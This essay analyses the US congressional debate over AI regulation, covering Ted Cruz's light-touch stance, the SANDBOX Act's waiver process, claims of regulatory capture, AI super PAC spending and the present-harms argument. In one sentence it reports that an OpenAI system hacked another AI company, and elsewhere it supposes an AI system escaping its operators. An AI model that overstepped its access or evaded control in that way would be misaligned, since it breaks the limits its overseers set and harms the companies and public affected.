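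Clinton's government chose restraint in regulating the internet, and its policy was that the private sector should lead electronic commerce. Clinton also signed a 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and a 1998 law that temporarily barred new state taxes on internet access. Cruz told a Senate hearing in September 2023 that this restraint was a conscious choice by both parties and that the United States now had the world's most successful internet companies (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*).

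Kraus grants that the argument has weight but points out that Washington did regulate in those years. The Justice Department sued Microsoft for abusing its dominance, and Congress passed a digital copyright law and a children's privacy law. The industry grew anyway. The history therefore shows that a young technology can thrive under a few rules, but it doesn't show that having almost no rules is what makes it thrive.

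Light rules may also have led to harm later. Kraus cites a 2024 survey of American teenagers in which 56 percent of those who used social media said it hurt their sleep and 5 percent said it helped. Cruz shares some of this worry. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he promotes a bill that would keep children under 13 off social media and stop companies from using algorithms to push content at anyone under 17.

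He could fairly reply that a light touch should work this way, with Congress letting the technology grow, seeing what goes wrong and then legislating. But that takes time. Social media was about two decades old when he made his proposal, and Congress could act late because the harm built up gradually. It could not wait that long if someone started a pandemic with an AI system's help. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, allowed for this problem in a statement that Cruz's office printed beneath his 2023 remarks. Cato opposed broad rules for AI but accepted targeted ones for harms "certain or highly likely to be catastrophic or irreversible". That standard is demanding, and few people who warn of catastrophe would call it highly likely. Still, under that standard the dispute is about how likely a catastrophe is, which can't be determined from the history of the internet.

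### The comparison with Europe

Cruz often compares the size of the United States and European Union economies. At two AI conferences in September 2025, he said that they were "virtually identical" in 1993 and that the American economy is now more than 50 percent larger. He blames the gap on Europe's "heavy-handed prior approval" of new technology, which he says killed its tech industry.

But he himself attributes the gap to both technology and the boom in shale oil and gas, and the shale boom has nothing to do with internet rules. Population growth also matters, since the US population has grown by about 30 percent since 1993, while that of today's EU countries has grown by less than 10 percent.

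A bigger problem is that most of the EU's major technology laws arrived long after the American giants had become dominant, as Kraus notes, so those laws can't explain that dominance. Kraus finds one early exception, a 2002 privacy directive that may have reduced investment in online advertising companies. The EU's main law on internet commerce, from 2000, barred member states from requiring prior approval for online services.

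The free-market R Street Institute defends Cruz's proposal in *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*. The paper repeats his claim about prior approval and adds that such approval "decimated innovation" in Europe, but it does not name a European rule that did so.

More recent evidence supports Cruz. In a 2025 survey for a trade association, 59 percent of small European firms developing AI said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 percent of American ones. Kraus also thinks Cruz has a point about fragmentation, because a European company that wants to grow may face 27 sets of national rules where the EU has no common one. Cruz uses this argument against state AI laws. It is a reason to want one national rulebook, but it gives little guidance on how strict that rulebook should be.

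### The letter about a British research group

Cruz also fears that Europeans are bringing their approach to Washington. On November 21, 2024, he wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research group based in Britain, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, organization or other "principal" to disclose the relationship.

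In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published in full, Cruz wrote that the Centre had sent comments to federal agencies, spoken at one of Schumer's AI Insight Forums and lobbied policymakers in Washington. He also wrote that it was hosting an invitation-only conference in San Francisco that week with Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body. He added that most of the Centre's officers and directors were foreign citizens, and that its American branch was a shell with a "virtual office".

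In the Senate Commerce Committee press release *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, Cruz's staff described his letter to Garland as a request for an investigation. In the letter itself, Cruz made a milder request, asking Garland to supply by December 12 the department's communications with the Centre and any record of its registration.

The law defines political activities broadly enough to include lobbying and public comments. But it also requires that someone act at a foreign principal's request or under its control, or do work that such a principal largely pays for. Cruz showed that the Centre and the British institute worked together, but he cited no instruction or payment from the British government. At one point he called the Centre the principal, which would make its American staff or branch the agents, yet he concluded that the Centre should register.

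The letter indicates how Cruz understood AI safety at the time. He wrote that "technocrats and academics" define the risks as disinformation, bias and damage to the environment, and he cited an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That report covers those subjects, but it also has sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Cruz left these out, much as his staff would later quote only the speech categories from NIST's guidance. He said the Centre appeared to focus on "left-wing social policy", but he also complained that it had helped shape a NIST draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models, a subject much closer to weapons than to social policy.

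### Fear and the agencies it leaves behind

In his September 2023 statement, Cruz complained of "Terminator-style fearmongering" about AI that builds weapons of mass destruction or becomes sentient and destroys humanity. He said AI was computer code and "not a murderous robot". He listed older inventions that had frightened people, including cars, typewriters, recorded sound and weaving machines. Each time, he said, the hysteria passed and people adapted.

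His list includes only fears he thinks proved groundless. It omits warnings that proved right, such as those from public health experts in the 1920s about leaded gasoline, which American drivers kept burning for decades. Cars are also an awkward example, because Americans adapted to them partly through driver's licenses, traffic laws and, from the 1960s, federal safety standards.

Cruz was referring to proposals for a licensing system, a new agency to "police computer code", and impact assessments before anyone could use an AI system, like those that federal law requires for projects affecting the environment. He said small companies would find such rules especially hard to meet, and he suspects that some large companies want the rules for that reason. "Let's pause before we regulate," he said, and he wanted Congress to begin by working out which laws already covered AI.

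He did not deny that there were risks, but the ones he discussed were misinformation, discrimination and security, which he had "a hard time viewing" as existential. Most people who worry about those three don't call them existential either. He addressed the claim that AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction only in his sentence about the Terminator.

Supporters have some evidence that rules outlive their purpose. The R Street Institute cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found the government had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations and had updated another 17 percent only once. These figures suggest that agencies rarely check whether their rules are obsolete, but they don't show how many are, because an old rule can still be a good one.

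AI policy has been much less permanent. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and within a month of Trump's return the Labor Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had taken AI guidance off their websites. A statute would be harder to undo than these executive actions, but Congress can give it an expiry date. The program in Cruz's own AI bill would end after 12 years, and a safety law could also include an end date.

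### China and the "killer robots" remark

Cruz says he has warned about losing the lead in AI to China since 2016, when he held what he calls the first congressional hearing on the subject. In a September 2025 op-ed, *Will AI's Future be American?*, he describes a Chinese plan to put AI into 90 percent of the country's economy by 2030. His concern is not only economic, because he predicts that the winner's values will spread with its technology. If China wins, he expects a world of "state-run surveillance and coercion". Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, argues similarly in *Senator Wicker Helping Maintain America's AI Edge*, published by his office, that any rules must begin with a "light touch".

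Cruz's line about preferring American killer robots to Chinese ones is part of this argument. It attracted wide attention in September 2026, but Cruz first used it more than a year earlier, in an episode of his podcast *Verdict* with Elon Musk. Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, a report on a May 2025 hearing with Sam Altman, quotes the line from a "recent interview".

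In this conversation, Musk gave the 10 to 20 percent estimate that Cruz was still repeating in 2026. Musk was estimating the chance within a decade, and he added that the glass was 80 to 90 percent full. In PolitiQuote's transcript, *We're in a race to win AI*, Cruz replies that the country is in a race with China and makes his remark about the robots. *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*, a Houston Chronicle article from Tribune News Service, takes this to mean that he thought the risk was worth running to beat China. That is a fair reading of his policy, but a quip is weak evidence for it.

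Cruz repeated and expanded on the line in an interview with Politico's Dasha Burns on September 10, 2026, two days after the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to *Si van a ser robots asesinos, que sean estadounidenses* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, Cruz said most technology leaders believed the United States was about six months ahead of China. If Washington shut down its AI industry, he argued, China would catch up in that time, pull far ahead and leave Americans without the tools to defend themselves.

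This is a serious argument against stopping unilaterally. It is weaker against a testing requirement, because a three-week test would use up only three weeks of a six-month lead. Congress might still consider that delay too long, but it would have to weigh it against the danger the test could reveal.

The argument also works better for some dangers than for others. Which country develops AI first matters a great deal if the fear is that a hostile government will use it as a weapon, but an American system that escapes its operators would be as dangerous as any other country's. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told the Chronicle that Cruz saw no perfect choice but felt the country had to beat China. Steinhauser added that "we're in the same boat" if either country builds something catastrophic.

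Cruz also told Politico that the Chinese were setting no limits. But since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer many chatbots to the public. Those rules undercut his claim, but because they are largely about political content, they also support his fears about Chinese values.

Not every rule slows the United States down. Kraus mentions a bill from Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, that would require location tracking in advanced AI chips to help keep them out of China and protect the American lead.

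### How a company would get a waiver

On September 10, 2025, Cruz released a framework with five aims: to encourage innovation, protect free speech, prevent a patchwork of state rules, stop abuses such as AI scams, and defend human dignity. The same day he introduced the framework's first bill, the SANDBOX Act. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out products under relaxed rules while officials watch. Britain opened one for financial technology in 2016, and several American states followed.

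Under the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a waiver would go through these steps:

1. A company applies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It names each federal rule it wants OSTP to waive or modify, and describes the benefits it expects, the foreseeable risks and its plan for reducing them.
2. OSTP has 14 days to send the application to the agencies that enforce those rules. They have 90 days to approve or deny it and can request 30 more. If an agency misses the deadline, OSTP presumes that it has no objection.
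3. An agency that refuses must give reasons. The company can then appeal to OSTP's director, who has 60 days to decide and may overrule the agency.
4. Before the waiver takes effect, the company signs an agreement on how it will limit the risks. It must report any harm to consumers within 72 hours.
5. The waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it up to four times, for a total of ten years. The director must grant each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company is breaking the agreement.

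The director could also apply for a waiver on OSTP's own initiative and decide the appeal if an agency refused. Other companies could then ask to use the same waiver. Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend, and both chambers could approve the changes by simple majority under a fast-track procedure.

When Cruz presented the bill at a hearing, he said a sandbox was "NOT a free pass", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*. The bill's text partly supports this claim. No waiver could suspend a statute or a state law, or take away a consumer's existing right to sue for damages. But as long as a company kept to its agreement, the government could not enforce the waived rule against it, including through criminal penalties.

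Kraus found that the US Chamber of Commerce wanted to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they refuse someone credit, since some AI models are hard to explain. Another group pointed to transport regulations that assume every vehicle has a human operator. The transport regulations are the better case for a sandbox, because a rule that assumes a driver makes little sense for a car without one, while the credit requirement protects people from the opaque decisions that AI makes more common.

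The R Street Institute defends the bill as a way to test policy by trial and error, with Congress deciding afterwards which rules to keep. Consumer groups oppose it because the waivers could last up to a decade, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Letter opposing S.2750*. A long trial is not a flaw in itself, and the bill's greater weakness is that a White House office eager to promote AI could overrule the agency that knows the risk. Sandboxes are also part of the European model, since the EU's AI Act, which Cruz attacks, requires every member state to set one up.

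Cruz's bill, S. 2750, would let AI companies seek waivers from federal rules, but it had little bearing on catastrophic risk when he introduced it. Trump had already revoked the main federal reporting rule for the most powerful models, so developers had little to seek relief from. The bill would matter more if Congress later passed a safety law, because companies could seek waivers even from rules that a statute expressly orders an agency to write. For example, a developer could ask for relief from an agency's testing rule on biological weapons, but not from a duty written into the statute itself. The agency could refuse on grounds of public safety, but the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy could overrule it. By mid-2026 the bill was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Bill Overview*.

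### Narrow laws and the Take It Down Act

Cruz does support some AI legislation. His model is the Take It Down Act, which he wrote with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't.

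In his statement to a July 2024 hearing (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*), he had recommended the bill as "a tailored solution to a real problem" and said that "hysterical, doomsday prophecies" were driving the case for broader rules. For everything else, he relies heavily on existing laws. Lenders and employers who use AI must still obey credit and civil rights laws, and people injured by a product can sue.

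This approach suits deepfakes because teenagers and their parents could describe what had happened to them, the offense was easy to define, and removing an image limits the damage. It also addresses Cruz's complaint that agencies were policing AI without authority from Congress, because in this case Congress granted the authority and set its limits.

Legislating only after a demonstrated abuse is much less suited to catastrophic risk. The Take It Down Act starts to work when a victim complains. Lawsuits also come after an injury, and no AI company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. If Congress waits for a demonstrated abuse before it acts against mass-casualty weapons, the first one may be a catastrophe. A law could still be narrow in subject, as Cruz wants, if it required tests for a few specified abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, but it would have to apply before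 anyone was harmed.

By September 2026 he seemed to accept part of this. He told Politico that Coxon's warning was frightening to read, and that there should be rules and limits if there were real risks of catastrophic harm. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that he was working with Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, on legislation about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Three years earlier he had treated talk of AI and weapons of mass destruction as science fiction.

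The senators were considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That goes well beyond the Take It Down Act, because officials could demand evidence of precautions before anyone was harmed. But the senators had not agreed on a text by the end of the month. Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that Cruz said he was frustrated and that any markup would have to wait until after the election.

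## Warnings of doom as a business strategy

In September 2026, while negotiating over that duty of care, Cruz was telling reporters that much of the industry's talk of danger looked like an attempt to shut out competitors. He had been making this charge for more than two years. He called it regulatory capture, in which companies turn rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps newcomers out, and that idea has followers in both parties.

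### Cruz's account of July 2024

Cruz set out the argument most fully on July 31, 2024, when the Senate Commerce Committee met to vote on a group of AI bills. His prepared remarks appear in the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He said that wealthy AI entrepreneurs and their corporate allies "hype up" their inventions as uniquely powerful and dangerous, and insist that the government save them from themselves. By his account, the companies then place former employees in the executive branch and Congress, where they write frameworks and bills about the responsible use of AI. When the bills appear, he said, the companies applaud lawmakers for creating a bureaucracy to protect the public from disinformation, bias, climate change and "the entire annihilation of the human race".

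Cruz predicted that broad AI rules would enrich consultants and contractors and protect large companies from competition, while "real innovation" moved to China. He named no company or former employee, but his claims are about what companies do, so other evidence can confirm or refute them.

### The milder version from JD Vance

Three weeks earlier, JD Vance, then an Ohio senator on the same committee, had made a more careful version of the argument at a hearing on privacy and AI. In Hendrix's transcript, Vance says he shares some of the safety concerns, such as predators using convincing chatbots to reach children. He worried that a legitimate concern would justify rules that "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have". He had noticed that the executives who warned Congress of terrible dangers often ran companies with a lead in AI, and he thought a law written under their pressure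 would benefit them more than consumers.

Vance's argument could hold even if everyone issuing the warnings is sincere. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, was harsher at the same hearing. He said only the largest companies could comply with sweeping rules, which was "precisely why" they supported them, and he described an "unholy alliance" between the Biden administration and big tech.

Both senators turned to the witness Morgan Reed, who led ACT, a trade group for app developers. Reed said the rules might shut out small firms, because if a federal agency licensed large language models, the companies that got licenses would be those worth trillions of dollars. But Bloomberg had reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of ACT's funding, so a very large company was paying for much of the case on behalf of small ones. Reed may still be right about licenses, and legislators have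 to judge his claim as they would a warning from OpenAI, by the reasons for it.

### September 2026

The argument spread after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the companies' call to slow AI development. Cruz told Raw Story that he had heard "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies". Rent-seeking means profiting from government favor instead of better products. He said the companies were asking Congress to put the government in charge and lock in their dominance.

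Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, recalled that businesses had often asked him for regulation when he was governor, and said "that means I don't want any competition". He also objected that people with families should not build something that will kill them. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the AI companies were "generating their own demand for future security products". Budd opposed a slowdown because China would not slow down, but he wanted the companies to put their engineering effort into safety, which would make little sense if the danger were only a sales pitch.

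House Republicans made similar arguments when speaking to Fox News. Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist, saw "a false sense of urgency" (Prior, 2026, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts*). He said any executive "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in his own company, so something else had to be going on. Brad Knott of North Carolina distrusted big businesses that wanted to use big government "to suppress competition" and argued that the public would be safer with more than one supplier of AI.

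Some Republicans disagreed with these members. Jay Obernolte wanted Congress to act before a "Chernobyl moment", and more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

Some writers on the left shared the suspicion. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argue that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending money so fast that finances could be the real reason they wanted a slowdown. As evidence, they mention that Altman cited safety when he postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. This evidence is ambiguous, because a company short of cash would normally want the sale sooner, although it might wait if it expected a poor price. They also object to a suggestion by Dario Amodei,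 Anthropic's chief executive, to let the biggest AI firms coordinate their pace, which they call "cartelization".

### What the argument needs

Regulatory capture can explain the push for AI safety laws only if three conditions hold. The companies must either disbelieve their own warnings or profit from them. The proposed rules must favor companies that already lead the market. And the companies must want those rules, which means supporting them both when a senator asks for their views and when a bill is close to passing.

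AI could be dangerous even if companies warn of catastrophe for commercial reasons. In the 1980s the chemical company DuPont came to support international limits on chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that were damaging the ozone layer, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The gases were harmful whether or not DuPont stood to profit from the limits, and governments were right to phase them out.

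The economist Bruce Yandle described a common version of this strategy in 1983, which he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because they could then sell it themselves. Such a coalition gives a legislator reason to check the bill for favors to the bootleggers, but it doesn't prove that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol.

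If a company would warn of catastrophe whether or not it believed in one, its warning gives a legislator no reason to think the danger is greater or smaller. Several of the members quoted above go further and treat the business motive as evidence that the danger is exaggerated, but that conclusion requires some evidence about AI systems themselves.

### Whether the companies believe it

Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote a well-known 2016 paper on preventing accidents in AI systems while he worked at Google, before Anthropic existed. Neither man had a lead in the AI market to protect then. Their early writings don't prove what either man believes today, since both have much more to gain now, but they make it unlikely that the companies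 invented the warnings as a lobbying tactic.

Scott and Downing have the better evidence of insincerity, which is that the companies keep building the systems. The companies reply that if one of them stopped, its rivals would carry on. This can be a convenient excuse, but Cruz makes the same argument about China, and a member who believes that the United States can't safely stop alone should at least understand why a company says this about its rivals.

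It's harder to say whether the warnings are profitable. A developer that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful, and Budd's question has some basis because AI companies do sell tools for finding security flaws. But the warnings also have drawbacks for the companies. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI after its system hacked another AI company. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen, who thinks the companies underestimated how much the public hates systems that their makers say will take jobs and "maybe kill us all".

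### Whom the rules would burden

Compliance often has a fixed cost, for lawyers, audits and paperwork, that a large company can spread over more sales. Europe's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, provides some evidence of this. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 percent within a week of the law taking effect. The market for those suppliers became about 17 percent more concentrated, and Google gained relative to its rivals. Cruz's fear about small companies is therefore reasonable for a rule that applies to all companies.

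Most proposals about catastrophic risk apply only to the largest developers, as Biden's reporting rule did. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests and precautions against catastrophic harm, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous. The state's later law, SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

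At the hearing where Vance and Schmitt spoke, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, recommended tiers of this kind for privacy rules. John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, said there that his own AI bill would protect the highest-risk uses without a burdensome audit or government "stamp of approval". A license for every language model would probably do what Reed predicted, but a testing duty that starts at $100 million would burden OpenAI and Google but not app developers.

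Thresholds do not answer every version of the objection. Computing power gets cheaper, so a limit that covers only a few companies today may cover many more in five years unless the law adjusts it. Small companies also often build on models that anyone can download and modify. If a law makes developers responsible for what strangers do with these models, developers may stop publishing them, and small companies would lose the models they build on even though the law exempts them. Opponents of SB 1047 made this argument in 2024, and critics of the industry's safety campaign made a similar one in 2026. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reports that these critics thought the campaign would sideline American companies that favor open-source models.

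An agreed slowdown raises a more serious competition concern than testing does. If the leading firms got permission to coordinate, and the limit bound everyone, the companies' ranking at the time of the agreement could become permanent. Wimbish and Dayen have identified this form of regulatory capture, which the testing bills do not involve.

### What the companies lobbied for

Cruz's account fits some of what the largest companies said in 2023. Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency to license the most capable models, and Microsoft also supported licensing. In October 2024, more than 60 companies and other organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, urged Congress to make the AI Safety Institute permanent by law. The companies were applauding a new federal body, as Cruz had said, but the institute relied on voluntary agreements, so it could hardly have kept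 a competitor out of the market.

Most of the large companies fought binding rules. Time magazine reported in June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony, that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. At the July 2024 hearing, Amba Kak, who studies AI policy, told the senators that big tech companies were arguing in policy papers for rules on what AI systems produce and none on how companies train them.

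SB 1047 was the clearest test, because it lacked only Governor Newsom's signature to become law. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, and the startup program Y Combinator. Anthropic asked for major changes, got many of them, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, supported the bill. If the bill was a trap for small competitors, the large AI companies should have profited from it, but most of them opposed it.

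Positions shifted as the bills became milder. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead. Both companies supported New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, by the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed a softened version that December, although industry groups had lobbied against it.

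Anthropic fits the regulatory capture argument better than its rivals do because it supports laws that would require much of what it already does. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused it in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". But Anthropic's support doesn't show that the industry as a whole wants regulation, because the largest AI companies are paying to stop it.

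Regulatory capture can also produce weak rules. By May 2025 Altman was telling Cruz's committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. That summer Tribune News Service reported that technology lobbyists wanted a federal testing process that would certify AI products and give the companies legitimacy, while leaving them free to operate as they saw fit. Certification that imposed few duties would look much like light-touch regulation, and it might suit a large company very well, especially if it overrode stricter state laws.

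### The money in the 2026 elections

AI companies' executives and investors were on both sides of the 2026 campaign, mainly through two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

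| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; Amodei gave $1 million personally |
| Spending in the Bores primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

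*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the super PACs opposed to state rules as backed by OpenAI, but later reports name OpenAI's president and investors as the donors. According to Sledge, Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of it went to elections. Even with such a condition, a gift can free an organization to spend its other money on campaigns.

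The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the two networks' spending on him at $21.3 million, slightly less than the total of the figures in Stan's account. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores, who came second to Micah Lasher, who also supported safety rules and had campaigned on AI safety.

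After that, the networks became more cautious. A week before the general election, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its money into safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, who lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counts $250 million from cryptocurrency and AI groups combined and finds that most of their spending on competitive races supported losing candidates. In August, Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that both sides had also spent money on state elections.

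This record is hard to reconcile with Cruz's claim that OpenAI's leaders warned of doom to obtain regulation, since the company's president helped pay for a campaign against an author of a safety law. The simplest explanation is that the industry is divided, and that some companies support action by Congress in general but oppose most of the specific laws that would bind them.

Skeptics have also had wealthy backers. The investor Peter Thiel, who has argued that AI regulation could lead to totalitarian government, gave more than $250,000 to Cruz's 2009 campaign for Texas attorney general and $1 million in 2012 to a group supporting Cruz for the Senate. Those gifts came long before the dispute over AI, and Tribune News Service found no sign of direct donations since. They are weak evidence of why Cruz holds his views, but they show how easily skeptics who question others' motives can have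 their own questioned.

### Former employees and paid fellows

Cruz's claim that companies place former employees in government has some support. Paul Christiano, who once led a safety research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the AI Safety Institute in April 2024. But he had left the company three years earlier and had since run a nonprofit research group, so saying that OpenAI placed him there would be an exaggeration.

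In Congress, the better evidence concerns donors. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, had placed fellows in federal agencies and on congressional staffs, including those of the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The foundation had long funded work on catastrophic risk from AI and had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Horizon denied promoting a policy agenda.

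Two months later Politico reported on a second program, in which Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped pay for six AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. This program is closer to what Cruz described, because some of the money came from AI companies themselves.

Both programs brought their funders' preferred subjects to the attention of offices with few technical experts. Whether they influenced the text of laws is less clear, because a fellow is one aide among several and the member decides what to introduce. An aide who believes in catastrophic risk might steer a senator toward testing rules, while one grateful to Google or Microsoft might steer the same senator away from them.

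Supporters of light regulation have also moved from industry into government. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the Trump White House on AI policy. Michael Kratsios came from the AI company Scale AI in 2025 to direct the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would handle waivers under Cruz's SANDBOX Act.

### What industry witnesses told the Judiciary Committee

Hearings offer another way to check the argument, because companies' statements there are on the record. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, March 2026) analyzed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, grouped passages from the hearings into themes and wrote memos on the participants' shared understandings of AI.

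Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses repeated and senators adopted. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits, such as cures for cancer. The second was that its development is inevitable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said the genie was out of the bottle, and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, used the same image. The third was what she calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies carry American values and that strict rules would help China. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses rather than the technology itself.

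Warnings of doom are not among the three arguments Leach found industry using. Altman told the first hearing that his worst fear was causing significant harm to the world, but Leach quotes him in her discussion of inevitability. He also said that a new law should not stop smaller companies, researchers or open-source developers, while Cruz accuses such executives of wanting the opposite. Leach suspects that Altman's statement was rhetoric. If industry did shape these hearings, the arguments she found it using are close to Cruz's own.

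The absence of doom from Leach's list does not mean that witnesses rarely mentioned it, because she was looking for framings that serve the industry, worked alone, and reports no count of how often each theme appeared. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* was planned as a handful of quotes, but the July 2023 hearing discussed doom at too much length for that. Leach also cannot tell whether senators learned these ideas from the witnesses or already held them. Her statement that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the industry is too strong. Her table labels eight of the 21 simply as tech industry, and three of those ran small companies working on synthetic voices or deepfakes. Including everyone with a partial or past connection brings the number to 13.

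### Warnings from people outside the companies

Congress would have heard warnings of AI catastrophe even if AI companies had never given them. Two of the three witnesses at the July 2023 hearing were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley. Both had signed an open letter that March asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's best model for at least six months, which no leading company did. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers without considering the effect on the company.

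Some former employees had a financial reason to keep quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. In September 2024, William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to make responsible decisions about highly capable AI.

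These people have interests of their own. Academics gain attention and grants from alarming predictions, and Bengio's nonprofit research group, LawZero, started in 2025 with money from donors who worry about AI risk. Several former employees have built new careers on their warnings. But they would gain nothing from shutting out a competitor to OpenAI or Google, and some of them support rules that both companies have fought. Members who think the danger is exaggerated have to answer these witnesses with evidence about the technology.

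## Existential risk as a distraction from present harms

Some Democrats have opposed laws on AI catastrophe because they say AI is already hurting people, and they want legislators to deal with those harms before dangers nobody has yet observed. They make this case without accusing anyone of greed or censorship. These members usually want more regulation of AI than Cruz does, but they may still join him in opposing a bill on catastrophic risk.

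### The case for starting with present harms

Congress has limited time to legislate. It enacts a few hundred laws in each two-year term, many of them minor, and a committee that spends a year on engineered viruses has less time for biased hiring software.

Present harms also have identifiable victims. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his daughters, because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Rumman Chowdhury, who once led work on AI accountability at Twitter, told a House Science hearing in June 2023 that a faulty algorithm had denied people of color kidney transplants, according to Hendrix's transcript. In testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, Public Citizen (2025) described harms such as fraud, workplace surveillance, automated discrimination and AI-generated sexual images of children as "no longer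 speculative".

Human extinction has never happened, and forecasts of it depend on reasoning about AI systems that developers have not built. Experts disagree greatly about the odds. Legislators who write rules to prevent it can't easily tell whether the rules work. They may require tests that nobody knows how to run, or restrict useful products and miss the real threat.

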